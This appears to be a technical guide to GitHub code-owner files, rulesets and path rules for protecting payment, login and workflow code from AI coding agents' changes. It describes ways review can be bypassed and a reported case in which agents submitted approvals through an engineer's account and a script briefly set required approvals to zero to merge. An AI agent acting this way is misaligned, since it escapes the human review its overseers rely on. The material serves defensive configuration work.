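# Code-owner files and path rules for protecting sensitive code from AI agents' changes

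## How a change reaches protected code when an agent writes it

Code-hosting platforms such as GitHub let a software team set rules that depend on which files a change touches. The team can accept a correction to the documentation with little review, but require someone on the payments team to approve a change to the code that charges customers' cards. Such a rule is called a *path rule*, after the path that gives a file's location in a project's folders. GitHub applies it by comparing the list of changed files with a list of patterns, regardless of what the change does inside those files.

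Teams first used path rules to decide which colleague should review which files. They now also apply them to the work of AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to take a task in ordinary language, edit the files and submit the result. A change normally enters a project through a formal proposal called a pull request. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), agents start 40% of pull requests on GitHub.

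### From a task to the main branch

An online shop might keep its code in one *repository*, which stores the project's files and the history of every change to them. The `/payments/` directory holds the code that charges cards, and `/auth/` holds the code that logs customers in. Scripts that change the database's structure are in `/db/migrations/`, and helper functions shared by the rest of the code are in `/lib/`. The `/.github/workflows/` directory holds instructions for GitHub Actions, the service that runs the shop's tests and puts new versions of the site online.

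A developer asks an agent to replace a deprecated logging call. The agent searches for the old call and edits four files, including code for payments, logins and deployment, which the developer never mentioned. It rewrites the shared function in `lib/log.ts` and updates `payments/charge.ts` and `auth/session.ts`, which both use the call. It also edits a workflow file, because one step there searches the test output for lines in the old format.

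The agent works on a *branch*, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. It saves its edits in *commits*, each a recorded set of changes, and then *pushes* (uploads) them to the platform. Pushing to the shop's repository requires *write access*, the permission to change the repository's contents. GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, has a tighter limit. According to GitHub's *Application card*, which describes the abilities and limitations of the company's Copilot agents, it cannot push to the main branch and can push to only one branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of an existing pull request on which someone has asked it to work.

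The next step is a pull request, which proposes merging the agent's branch into a *base branch*, here the main one. GitHub's card describes the agent as opening the pull request itself. In *Agent execution limits and protections*, a Microsoft training unit on the same product, the agent only prepares the branch, and a person decides whether to open a pull request. Once it is open, colleagues can read the changed lines and the automated test results on its page. The page also has a merge box, which shows any steps still required before the change can be merged, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

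A *review* is a colleague's reading of the pull request, with comments and usually a verdict. An *approval* is a favorable verdict that the platform can count. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approvals from people with write access before anyone merges into a given branch. *Merging* brings the changes into the base branch, which is when the shop's new code starts on its way to customers. Copilot cannot merge its own pull requests.

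In September 2026 GitHub opened a public preview in which its automated reviewer, Copilot, can approve pull requests, and its approvals count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) states that a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The shop could let Copilot approve changes in `/lib/` and leave approval of changes in `/payments/` to people.

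### Whose account the agent uses

GitHub applies its rules to accounts, so it matters which account an agent uses to push a change (the *agent account*). The two common arrangements look quite different on GitHub.

Copilot cloud agent's commits list Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and each commit message links to a log of the session. In its advice to companies preparing to enable the agent, GitHub writes that Copilot is subject to rulesets "just like human developers". GitHub applies a stricter rule to Copilot's changes in repositories that require approvals, where approval from the person who asked for the change does not count. *Review output from Copilot* says that another reviewer has to approve. Without that restriction, a developer could have the agent write a change, then approve and merge it without a second person reviewing it.

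Other agents run on a developer's machine and use that developer's credentials. Copilot CLI, a command-line tool, can work this way. By default it asks permission before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, but a developer can grant all permissions in advance, and people who run it in "autopilot" mode typically do, according to GitHub's card. When such an agent pushes, GitHub records the developer as the one who pushed. The commits may or may not mention the agent. Any path rule therefore applies as if the developer had made the change, with all the developer's permissions and exemptions.

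Those exemptions can be large. By default, GitHub's older branch protection rules do not apply to a repository's administrators. If the developer who wants the logging call replaced is also an administrator of the shop's repository, an agent using the developer's account could push the four edits straight to the main branch, whereas under Copilot's account they would wait for approval. The developer's credentials may also let the agent submit reviews, depending on their permissions. If the developer is responsible for `/payments/`, the agent's approval of a colleague's pull request would appear as the developer's own.

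### Request, approval and block

Path rules come in three strengths, and each takes effect at a different moment in the life of a change.

The mildest safeguard is a request for review. A team adds a *CODEOWNERS file* to the repository, a text file that maps file-name patterns to the people or teams who are the *code owners* of the matching files. When someone opens a pull request that touches an owned file, GitHub asks its owners for a review. For the logging change, GitHub would notify both the payments team and the security team. The CODEOWNERS file alone doesn't require their approval, so the pull request can merge before either team has looked. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that owners get no automatic request for a draft pull request, and that GitHub notifies them once someone marks it as ready. An agent can therefore leave a change to `payments/charge.ts` in a draft for days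 before the payments team hears of it, though this does no harm as long as the branch stays unmerged and nothing runs its code.

When approval is required, the agent can still push, open the pull request, run the tests and answer comments, but GitHub blocks the merge until the required reviewers have approved. Administrators can require approval from code owners, or they can use the *required reviewer rule*, which requires a set number of approvals from a named team when certain files change. This rule belongs to a *ruleset*, a set of rules that administrators keep in the platform's settings rather than in the repository's files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the examples of requiring one review from the data platform team for any change to a `*.sql` file and two from the security team for changes to authentication files.

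All the changes in a pull request merge together. If the shop protects `/payments/` and `/auth/` in this way, the harmless edit to `lib/log.ts` has to wait for both teams to approve, unless someone splits the work into several pull requests.

The strongest form of protection is a *push rule*, which makes GitHub reject pushed commits that change a listed path. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, these rules apply to every push to the repository, whatever the branch, so the agent can't avoid them by using its private `copilot/` branch. If the shop lists `/.github/workflows/`, GitHub rejects a commit that contains all four edits, and there is no pull request for anyone to read. The agent then has to make the commit again without the workflow file or leave the job to an account that the ruleset's bypass list exempts from the rule. When GitHub (2024) introduced push rules, it presented them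 partly as a way to "limit who can make updates to sensitive files like your Actions workflows".

Requiring approval before a merge is probably enough for `payments/charge.ts`, since a mistake there does no harm until the code goes live. Workflow files should be protected at the push, because GitHub Actions can run them from a branch before any merge, and they may have access to passwords and keys. GitHub partly addresses this for its own agent, Copilot. By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's pushes until someone with write access has inspected the change and pressed a button. Administrators can turn that safeguard off, and it covers only Copilot's pushes, so a push under a developer's name starts the workflows as usual.

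Here, a *protected path* is a file or directory where a rule blocks changes or requires approval for them. A directory listed in the CODEOWNERS file is not protected if its owners only receive review requests.

GitHub added these features over almost nine years. It launched the CODEOWNERS file in July 2017, modeled on the OWNERS files of the Chromium browser project, with an option to require owner approval from the start (*Introducing code owners*, 2017). Rulesets became generally available in July 2023 and push rules in September 2024. The required reviewer rule appeared in November 2025 and left preview in February 2026.

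### The argument for path rules

Careful review takes time, and agents produce a lot of code to review. Path rules are meant to reduce that work. If the edits that could do serious harm fall in a few known places, a team can have a competent reviewer check those places and give the rest a lighter check. GitHub applies this reasoning when it advises companies to use a CODEOWNERS file to make specific teams the owners of the files that configure Copilot itself, and to require their approval for any edit to those files.

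For a protected path that requires an approval, the argument needs four premises:

1. Serious damage can be located by file path.
2. The rule binds the account the agent uses.
3. The named owner is the right person to judge the code, and is still there.
4. The owner has time to read the change.

If all four premises hold for a change, someone who understands the dangerous part will have had a real chance to stop it. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and that is enough to let a bad change through. If a rule blocks the change outright, an owner doesn't have to read it, at least until someone asks for an exception, but the block still depends on the premises about location and accounts.

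The logging task casts some doubt on the premise about location. The shop protects only the obvious paths, which don't include `/lib/`, but the agent rewrote a function in `lib/log.ts` that both the payment code and the login code now call. Suppose the new version logs everything it receives, including card numbers and session tokens. The payments team sees one changed line in `payments/charge.ts`, a call to a function with a slightly different name, and approves it. The team has complied with the rule, but the fault is in a file that no rule covers, and a reviewer would have to follow the call out of the protected directory to find it.

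Whether the rule applies to the agent depends on settings that a team can check: which account pushes, what role that account has, and who is exempt. The answer can differ between two agents in one repository, or between two developers who run the same agent. If a team tests its rules with Copilot and finds that they hold, it still knows very little about whether they would hold for a command-line agent on an administrator's laptop.

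The premise that owners understand the code they review depends on a line of text in the code-owner file. If that line assigns `/payments/` to a team and the team's only payments specialist moves to another job, the line stays the same and the other members can still approve changes. GitHub checks that the approving account has the right membership and permissions, but it can't check whether the person behind the account understands how the shop charges a card.

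Owners' time is also limited. Commits and pushes reached new highs this year, according to GitHub's annual report on platform activity, *Octoverse* (2026), and agents can add to the number of proposed changes without adding people who understand the payment code. Four small edits are easy to review, but the same request in a company with several hundred services could produce a pull request that touches dozens of protected paths. Each path would have an owner who has other work and sees a trivial-looking change to a log line. GitHub records the approval the same way whether the owner spent ten seconds or an hour on the review.

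## Code-owner files and required owner approval

Researchers who study software projects usually work out who owns a file from who wrote it. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) counts a developer as a "contribution-based owner" of a file if they wrote at least 5% of its lines.

A CODEOWNERS file records who is assigned to own code, not necessarily who wrote it. If someone with write access to the repository adds a line that names the payments team for `/payments/`, GitHub treats that team as the owner, even if nobody on it has ever edited the code. Lulla and colleagues identified 10,287 individual owners in the CODEOWNERS files of popular GitHub projects, and 8,114 of them (79%) were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers.

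A code owner can be the right reviewer without having written any of the code, as a security engineer might be for login code. Declared ownership also has an advantage when agents write the code, because it doesn't change with every edit. By the 5% measure, an agent that rewrites a tenth of `payments/charge.ts` becomes one of the file's owners, which doesn't help anyone looking for a reviewer. However, an entry in a CODEOWNERS file doesn't show that the owner knows the code.

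### Where the file lives and which copy counts

GitHub looks for the CODEOWNERS file first in the `.github/` directory, then in the repository's root (its top-level folder), then in the `docs/` directory, and uses the first one it finds. If the shop kept its file in the root and someone later added another in `.github/`, GitHub would ignore every rule in the old file. A developer who opened the old file would have no reason to think it was no longer in use.

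The file can also differ between branches. GitHub uses the copy on the pull request's base branch, so when an agent proposes a change to the main branch, GitHub looks up the owners of the changed files in the main branch's copy. The agent's edits to the copy on its own branch have no effect until they are merged. GitHub also uses the shop's file when a pull request to the shop's main branch comes from a *fork*, a separate copy of the repository under another account.

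A release branch that the shop split off last year therefore still has last year's owners, and a branch without a CODEOWNERS file has none. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, part of the manual for a system that runs agents inside GitHub Actions, describes a setting that lets an agent pick a base branch that matches a permitted pattern, such as `release/*`. A team that turns this on needs an up-to-date CODEOWNERS file and a rule requiring owner approval on every branch the agent can pick.

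GitHub doesn't load a CODEOWNERS file of 3 MB or more, so it requests no reviews from code owners. At 60 characters a line, 3 MB is about 50,000 lines. A script that writes one line for each file in a very large repository might produce a file that long.

### Matching files to owners

Each line of the file has a pattern and one or more owners. An owner can be a person (`@username`), a team (`@organization/team`) or, in most cases, an email address that belongs to a GitHub account. Owners need write access to the repository. If the owner is a team, the team itself must have write access, even if every member already has it in some other way.

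The patterns mostly follow the rules of *gitignore* files, which list the files that the version-control program Git should ignore. An asterisk alone matches every file, and `*.ts` matches every TypeScript file in any directory. A leading slash ties the pattern to the root, so `/payments/` matches everything inside the top-level payments directory and its subdirectories, while `payments/` matches any payments directory anywhere in the repository. The pattern `payments/*` matches `payments/charge.ts` but not files in subdirectories, such as `payments/refunds/partial.ts`.

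Suppose the shop keeps this file at `.github/CODEOWNERS`:

```
*           @shop/dev
/payments/  @shop/payments
/auth/      @shop/security
/.github/   @shop/platform
```

For each changed file, GitHub uses the last matching line. The first line matches everything and makes the development team, `@shop/dev`, the default owner. The agent's edit to `lib/log.ts` matches no other line, so it goes to that team. `payments/charge.ts` matches the first and second lines. The second comes later, so only the payments team owns the file. Likewise, `auth/session.ts` goes to the security team, and the workflow file, say `.github/workflows/deploy.yml`, goes to the platform team.

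Lulla and colleagues collected 645 valid CODEOWNERS files from GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories, and 244 of them contained only the asterisk rule, which matches every file. Those projects use the file to name default reviewers, so a change to a payment function goes to the same people as a spelling correction.

Now suppose the shop hires frontend developers who would like to see changes to TypeScript code. Someone, or an agent acting on a request, adds a line at the bottom:

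```
*.ts        @shop/frontend
```

The line takes three of the four files away from their owners, although it looks as if it only adds the frontend team as a reviewer.

| Changed file | Owner before | Owner after |
|---|---|---|
| `lib/log.ts` | `@shop/dev` | `@shop/frontend` |
| `payments/charge.ts` | `@shop/payments` | `@shop/frontend` |
| `auth/session.ts` | `@shop/security` | `@shop/frontend` |
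| `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` | `@shop/platform` | `@shop/platform` |

GitHub no longer requests reviews from the payments team for the code that charges cards, or from the security team for the code that handles logins. The payments team would still get review requests for changes to `payments/fees.json`, because that file doesn't end in `.ts`, and these occasional requests may well keep the team from noticing that the others have stopped. GitHub also shows no error message, because the new line is valid.

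The fix is to put the general line above the specific ones, directly after the asterisk line. The frontend team then owns `lib/log.ts`, and the directories go back to their own teams. If the shop wants both teams to be notified of TypeScript changes in `/payments/`, it has to name them on one line after the line for the directory, for example `/payments/**/*.ts @shop/payments @shop/frontend`. If two lines have the same pattern, only the later one applies.

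Other mistakes have a similar effect. Paths are case sensitive, so `/Payments/` matches nothing in the shop's repository, and the card code falls back to the development team. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax, so the files fall to whichever earlier line matches them. GitHub does highlight syntax errors when someone opens the file on the website. When it introduced this feature, it acknowledged that one faulty line could previously stop the whole file from loading (GitHub, 2022). Such errors still occur in well-known projects. Of the 675 CODEOWNERS files that Lulla and colleagues found, 30 were invalid because of syntax or path errors.

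Anyone who knows gitignore files may also try to write an exception with an exclamation mark. A line such as `!/payments/fixtures/`, meant to spare the payments team from reviewing test data, doesn't work in a CODEOWNERS file. The way to make an exception is a line that has a pattern but no owner:

```
/payments/           @shop/payments
/payments/fixtures/
```

The second line is the last match for the test data, and it lists no owner. According to GitHub, anyone with write access can then approve changes there. The test data doesn't fall back to the payments team, as it would if the line were invalid and GitHub skipped it. If someone deletes a team's name from a line but leaves the pattern, perhaps after a reorganization, the directory loses its owner. The line is still valid, so GitHub has no error to report.

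The quickest way to check who owns a file is to open it on GitHub and hover over the shield icon in its header. A tooltip names the owner and the line in the CODEOWNERS file that assigned it. Checking `payments/charge.ts` and `auth/session.ts` this way after any edit to CODEOWNERS takes a minute and would show that the frontend team had accidentally become their owner.

### Making the owners' approval compulsory

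With only this file in place, GitHub asks four teams to review the logging change, but the pull request can merge before any of them responds. To require the owners' approval before merging, an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners". GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* lists the option under "Require a pull request before merging", and rulesets have an equivalent. The setting applies only to the branches the rule covers.

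A repository's files don't show whether code-owner approval is required, because the CODEOWNERS file looks the same whether or not it is. Rulesets make this easier to find out, because anyone who can read the repository can view them, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

*Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends requiring code-owner approval because otherwise any contributor with write access can approve a pull request. It rates the lack of this requirement as a low-severity problem. That rating is fair for a small team in which everyone knows all the code, but it is harder to defend for the shop, where someone who works on page layouts could give the only approval on an agent's change to the card code.

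The setting matters more if the shop also uses *auto-merge*, with which GitHub merges a pull request automatically once it meets all the requirements. If owner approval isn't one of them, the change can be merged before the payments team has read the review request. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, recommends that maintainers combine CODEOWNERS entries with rulesets that turn auto-merge off for any pull request touching sensitive infrastructure directories, such as `.github/workflows/`. It also recommends that these pull requests get at least one approval from a person other than the author. Required owner approval already makes auto-merge wait for the owner, but turning auto-merge off also means that a person has to decide whether to merge after the approvals are in.

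### Whose approval is enough

Once the setting is on, each changed file that has an owner needs approval from one of its owners. A single owner's approval can cover all the files matched by the same line, but files matched by different lines may need separate approvals.

Approval from any one owner on the matching line is enough. If a line names `@shop/payments @shop/frontend`, a frontend developer can approve a change to the card code without the payments team. Adding a second team to a line therefore lets more people approve a change, although the person who added it may have wanted a second check. A team that wants approval from both has to use the required reviewer rule.

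Files matched by different lines need separate approvals. In *CODEOWNER Required Reviews*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum, a user did not understand why a pull request needed more than one reviewer. Another user correctly guessed that it changed files matching two patterns with different owners, as a pull request might if it changed both JavaScript code and documentation.

The agent's logging change affects files matched by all four lines of the shop's original code-owner file, so it needs approval from the development, payments, security and platform teams. With the frontend line at the bottom, it needs approval only from frontend and platform. One person can approve for more than one team. Someone on both the payments and security teams can approve the changes to both directories with one review, which is convenient in a small company but leaves that person as the only check on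 both.

The number of required approvals is a separate setting. If the shop requires two approvals and turns on owner review, a change to `payments/charge.ts` needs one approval from the payments team and one more from anyone with write access, even someone who has never seen the payment code.

A code owner's objection can be overridden. When a reviewer formally requests changes, GitHub blocks the merge until that person approves, but anyone with write access can dismiss the objection if the reviewer isn't available. The change still needs an owner's approval, which another member of the payments team can give, and it can then be merged over the first member's objection. Administrators can restrict who may dismiss reviews, and they probably should for protected paths.

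#### When an owner asked for the change

A line with a single owner causes trouble when that owner is also the one using the agent. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. When Copilot cloud agent is the author, approval from the person who asked for the change doesn't count either. So if the line for `/payments/` names one engineer, and that engineer asks the agent to change `payments/charge.ts`, nobody can give the owner's approval. The company would have to add a second owner or let an administrator override the rule. Adding an owner is much better, because a team that gets used to overriding a rule for harmless changes will do it for risky ones too. Naming a team with at least two active members as the owner avoids the problem.

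When GitHub announced that Copilot's approvals can count toward the required number, it didn't say whether they can also replace a code owner's approval. Until a team has tested how the two settings interact, it would be sensible to exclude directories with specialist owners from the paths that Copilot may approve.

#### Commits that arrive after the approval

By default, an owner's approval of a pull request still stands after an agent pushes new commits to it. For example, the payments team might approve the one-line change in `payments/charge.ts`. A colleague might then comment asking the agent to tidy up the error handling, and the agent would push a new commit to the same file.

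GitHub offers two remedies. The first dismisses approvals when a new commit changes the *diff*, the set of changed lines that the reviewer saw, so the payments team has to approve again. The second keeps the older approvals but requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub presents the second as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends the first to teams worried that someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request.

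Dismissal is the safer choice for code with specialist owners. As GitHub describes it, the second option requires a new approval from an authorized reviewer, who may not be an owner. A member of the development team could therefore approve the agent's last commit while the payments team's approval of an earlier version still satisfied the owner requirement. However, dismissal can also remove approvals when nobody has touched the agent's branch, for instance when a related pull request merges into the main branch and alters the diff.

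### Drafts that never reach the owners

GitHub doesn't automatically ask code owners to review draft pull requests, and agents open a lot of drafts. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, when someone assigns an issue to Copilot cloud agent, the agent opens a draft, works on it, and then requests a review from that person. A code owner such as the payments team gets no automatic review request until someone marks the draft as ready. GitHub's system for running agents inside Actions also creates pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent can't override that setting.

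Other agents are less predictable. In *Cloud Agents API*, a July 2026 thread on the support forum of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, a customer reported that 15 pull requests in a row had opened as ready for review and the next one as a draft, although the instructions were identical. A few days later, the customer started two agents about two minutes apart with the same request, and only one produced a draft. Cursor's staff replied that its cloud agents open drafts by default but can be told to mark them as ready, and that the result can vary because it depends on the prompt. The customer's prompt already included that instruction, but the pull request remained a draft.

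Code owners receive no review request while a pull request is a draft. This can delay work, but it doesn't weaken the protection. GitHub's *Draft pull requests* (2019) explains that nobody can merge a draft. If a nightly job has an agent repair a broken build and the result stays in draft, the fix may wait until somebody happens to look.

Teams can deal with this in two ways. The person who gave the agent the task can contact the code owners early, since GitHub has listed on a draft's page the owners it will ask later since 2022. Or the automation can assign a reviewer itself. For example, GitHub describes an agent that writes documentation for Aspire, a Microsoft development framework. The agent always opens drafts, and the workflow assigns each one to a subject specialist.

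### Who owns the CODEOWNERS file

Anyone with write access can propose a change to the CODEOWNERS file, including an agent using an account with that access. GitHub applies the copy of the file on the base branch, so the change doesn't affect who must approve the pull request that contains it. If an agent adds the `*.ts` line and edits `payments/charge.ts` in the same pull request, the old rules apply to both edits, and the payments team still has to approve the payments edit.

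Two pull requests can avoid the payments team's review. The first adds only the `*.ts` line. After it merges, the second changes `payments/charge.ts` and needs only the frontend team's approval. Both comply with the rules in force at the time. This can happen without bad intent, since a developer tired of waiting for the payments team might ask an agent to "send TypeScript reviews to frontend", and the agent would make the change.

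The protection therefore depends on who must approve the first pull request. In the shop's case, the platform team must approve it, because the code-owner file is in `.github/` and its last line assigns that directory to `@shop/platform`. If the file were in the root, only the asterisk rule would match it, and any member of the development team could approve a change to everyone's rules.

GitHub advises keeping the CODEOWNERS file in `.github/` and making the repository's owner the owner of either the file or the whole directory. This location also helps because GitHub searches `.github/` first, so nobody can displace the file by adding another one elsewhere. It also makes sense to put the line that protects the file at the very bottom, because a second `*` line added below it would override the owners of every file in the repository, including CODEOWNERS.

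An owner still has to understand what a proposed line will do, and the `*.ts` line looks harmless. The shield icon also helps here, because its tooltip shows a file's owner on the branch the reader is viewing. Before approving, a member of the platform team can switch to the agent's branch, open `payments/charge.ts` and see that the owner has become `@shop/frontend`.

Few projects give the CODEOWNERS file its own owner. Of the 645 valid files that Lulla and colleagues examined, 16 had a line for `/.github/CODEOWNERS`, 48 had one for `/.github/`, and 17 had one for `.github/`. Many others rely on the asterisk, which appeared in 410 files and gives the CODEOWNERS file the same owner as everything else unless a later line matches it. At least 154 projects, almost a quarter, therefore had none of these four patterns. Some of them may cover the file with a rarer pattern. In the rest, the CODEOWNERS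 file has no owner, so requiring owner approval would not stop anyone with write access from approving a change to it.

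## Rules that require a named team's approval for certain files

The required reviewer rule blocks a merge until enough members of a named team have approved. Because the rule is stored in GitHub's settings, nobody can weaken it through a pull request. One rule can name up to 15 teams and require 0 to 10 approvals from each. If the number is 0, GitHub adds the team to the pull request to notify its members, but the merge doesn't wait for their approval. Members' approvals count only if the team has write access to the repository.

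Each team has its own list of patterns. If two lists match the same file, both teams have to approve, whereas in a CODEOWNERS file only the last matching line applies. The lists also allow exceptions with an exclamation mark, which GitHub had added by the time the rule left preview in February 2026. The shop could give the payments team this list:

```
payments/**/*
!payments/fixtures/**/*
```

The second line exempts the test data. Reversing the two lines would cancel the exemption, because the broader pattern would match the test data again.

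GitHub's page on rulesets describes the pattern syntax as that of gitignore files, but *REST API endpoints for rules*, GitHub's manual for programs that manage rulesets, describes it as fnmatch, a different matching convention. A short pattern such as `payments/` covers a whole directory in a gitignore file but may match no files under fnmatch. The longer form above should work either way, but it is worth testing with a harmless pull request that edits a file several folders down, to see whether GitHub requires the team's approval.

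### One approval from payments and two from security

Suppose the shop wants three approvals for any change to `payments/charge.ts`: one from the payments team, which knows how charging works, and two from the security team, because the code handles card numbers. An administrator can set this up on the website or send GitHub the following settings, where 101 and 102 stand for the payments and security teams:

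```
"required_approving_review_count": 1,
"required_reviewers": [
  { "file_patterns": ["payments/charge.ts"],
    "minimum_approvals": 1,
    "reviewer": { "id": 101, "type": "Team" } },
  { "file_patterns": ["payments/charge.ts"],
    "minimum_approvals": 2,
    "reviewer": { "id": 102, "type": "Team" } }
]
```

A CODEOWNERS file on GitHub can't require approvals from two teams for one file, even with owner approval required. Raising the general minimum to three approvals brings in more people, but not necessarily from the right teams.

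| Setup | Approvals that are enough for `payments/charge.ts` |
|---|---|
| One CODEOWNERS line naming both teams | One, from either team |
| A payments line followed by a security line | One, from security |
| One line naming both teams, with a general minimum of three | One from either team and two from anyone with write access |
| Required reviewer rule | One from payments and two from security |

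In *Allow only specific people or team to approve a PR*, a thread on an old GitHub forum, mantzas asked how to require three approvals from the team that owned the code. A reply said GitHub could require only one approval from the team. The limit comes from GitHub's version of the code-owner file. On GitLab, a code-owner file can have sections, and if two sections list the same path with different reviewers, the change needs an approval for each section.

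The first setting in the example, the general minimum, applies to every pull request into the branches the ruleset covers. Honeydew, a data software vendor, tells its customers to set it to zero so that only the protected folder needs approval. In the shop, that would let an agent's change to `lib/log.ts` merge without review, so a minimum of one is better.

If the security team must supply two approvals, it needs at least three members, because authors can't approve their own pull requests. It needs more if people take holidays. Someone who belongs to both the payments and security teams would probably count toward both requirements, so two people could be enough where the shop expected three.

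#### A team of people

The rule can also keep agents from supplying the required approval. GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approvals toward the general minimum, but Copilot isn't a member of the payments team, so its approval shouldn't satisfy a rule that names that team. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends creating a team of all the trusted humans who should approve pull requests and requiring that team's approval before any merge.

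A rule requiring a named team's approval works only if agents can't use the team members' accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account, and their jobs included reviewing colleagues' pull requests and submitting approvals. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 71 of the 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by an automated dependency updater, had only approvals that an agent had submitted this way. Manji had made some of the approval decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

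Bashi AI required approval from an account other than the author's, but that account didn't have to belong to a named team. Requiring a named team's approval wouldn't have helped if Manji's account belonged to that team. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and letting only people hold credentials that can approve changes.

### Using the rule with a CODEOWNERS file

In its February announcement, GitHub wrote that the rule "augments CODEOWNERS files but doesn't replace them". GitHub still recommends using a CODEOWNERS file to record who owns what, name individuals as reviewers, and request optional reviews.

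Having both a CODEOWNERS file and a ruleset helps when one of them is wrong. If someone adds the `*.ts` line that makes the frontend team the owner of all TypeScript code, the ruleset still requires approval from the payments and security teams for `payments/charge.ts`. If someone forgets to add a new directory to the ruleset, the default owners in the CODEOWNERS file still get a review request.

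#### Who can change the policy

An agent with write access can propose an edit to a CODEOWNERS file, but changing a ruleset requires admin access or a custom role with permission to edit repository rules. Changing one through GitHub's API requires a token with write permission for "Administration". An agent doesn't need that permission to push code and shouldn't have it.

At Bashi AI, the agents had administrator access through Manji's account. On 29 September 2026, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. The script changed an older branch protection rule, but an administrator's credentials would allow the same change to a ruleset.

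An administrator can change a setting without a pull request for colleagues to read, unlike a change to the CODEOWNERS file. Because the company's GitHub plan didn't allow access to its audit log through the API, Manji reconstructed the history of the settings from a change log and the agents' saved transcripts.

#### Teams only

A CODEOWNERS file can name one person, but the required reviewer rule accepts only teams. The rule is therefore unavailable in repositories owned by an individual's account, which have no teams. A company with a single payments expert would have to create a team for that person, and could add a deputy to it.

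Because the rule names a team, nobody has to edit it when an engineer joins or leaves. But whoever manages the team's membership also decides who can approve changes to the card code, perhaps without knowing it.

#### From one branch to a whole company

A CODEOWNERS file applies only to the branch it is on, but a ruleset can match several branches by name, so one required reviewer rule can cover both `main` and `release/*`. Administrators can also define the rule for an organization (a company's shared account on GitHub) or for an enterprise, which can contain several organizations.

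A company-wide rule suits files that have the same location in every repository. A company with 300 repositories could use one rule to require the security team's approval for changes to `.github/workflows/` in all of them, whereas CODEOWNERS would require 300 separate files. A company-wide rule for `payments/charge.ts` would do little if other repositories keep their card code somewhere else. The company must also give the security team write access to each repository. Otherwise, the members' approvals wouldn't count, and any pull request that changed a workflow would be blocked.

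### When the code changes after the approval

Three approvals for `payments/charge.ts` don't protect much if the agent can push different code afterwards. GitHub can dismiss outdated approvals or require someone other than the pusher to approve the latest push, but both options add reviews.

If all three reviewers of the shop's card code have approved a change and the agent pushes one more commit, dismissing their approvals means three repeat reviews, while requiring approval of the latest push means one. If the agent pushes twice and the reviewers respond each time, the totals are six and two. Reviewers can avoid most of these repeat reviews by leaving comments and withholding approval until the agent has finished.

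Most pull requests won't take that much work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most of the agents' pull requests merged without revision, and that the revised ones had a median of two further commits. People's pull requests followed much the same pattern. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) did count 11.8% more exchange rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code than human-written code. Agents probably add to the work mainly by opening more pull requests, and much less by revising each one more often.

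Administrators can't limit either setting to certain paths. Both apply to every pull request into the branches the ruleset covers, so if the shop turns on dismissal to protect its card code, a spelling fix in the documentation will also need a new approval after each revision.

#### What dismissal cost one company

Bashi AI used approval dismissal. Over less than three weeks, Manji counted 106 approvals that GitHub dismissed on 84 of 332 pull requests (about a quarter). All but one of those 84 received a new approval before merging.

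Only 26 of the dismissals followed new commits on top of the approved code. Another 29 came from merging the main branch into the pull request's branch to update it. The other 51 happened after a person or an agent rewrote the branch's history, which may or may not have changed the code. Routine upkeep therefore caused a good part of the repeat reviewing.

One of the company's two engineers described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", so dismissal probably adds little work for a team that needs one approval. However, the same engineer said that these repeat reviews added little, and a reviewer who approves many of them without much thought may do the same with one that matters. The shop would also need three people to return to the page each time, and the change would have to wait for the slowest of them.

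Updating a branch can undo its approvals. With either setting on, including the latest-push setting, GitHub dismisses approvals if the branch's *merge base* (the last commit it shares with the main branch) brings in new changes after the review.

In a busy repository, an agent can get stuck repeatedly updating its branch and seeking new approvals. When administrators require automated tests to pass, GitHub by default also requires the branch to be up to date. If another pull request merges first, the agent has to update its branch, which may remove its approvals, and a third pull request may merge before the reviewers approve the branch again. Administrators can turn off the up-to-date requirement, at the risk of merging two changes that pass their tests separately but fail together. A safer option is to have the agent update its branch just before it asks for the final approvals.

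Automatic dismissal of outdated approvals works only on the branches that the rule covers. In October 2026, Bashi AI's agents had split a redesign into a stack of eight pull requests. Seven were to merge into one another's working branches before the combined change went to main. An engineer approved all eight. An agent then merged the seven in 58 seconds, and six of those approvals were for versions that earlier merges had already replaced. The company protected only its main and production branches, so nothing blocked the merges.

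When the combined change came to main, GitHub had correctly dismissed the engineer's approval of the last pull request. The engineer approved again about half an hour later, this time for 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. The dismissal ensured that someone approved the final version, but the records can't show how closely anyone read it.

#### Who made the latest push

Requiring approval of the latest push is a weaker safeguard when the agent has its own account. If the agent made the last push under its own name, any authorized person's approval satisfies the setting. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that in agents' pull requests fixing problems in changes merged earlier, agents wrote on average 87.4% of the commits added between the first push and the merge. For `payments/charge.ts`, dismissing earlier approvals after each new push is therefore worth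 the extra reviews.

The setting is more useful when agents work through developers' accounts. Suppose one payments engineer opens a pull request and a second uses an agent to push a correction to it from their own account. Without the setting, the second engineer can approve the pull request, including the agent's code. With it, a third person has to approve, because the first engineer is the author and the correction came from the second engineer's account. A team of two therefore couldn't merge the pull request.

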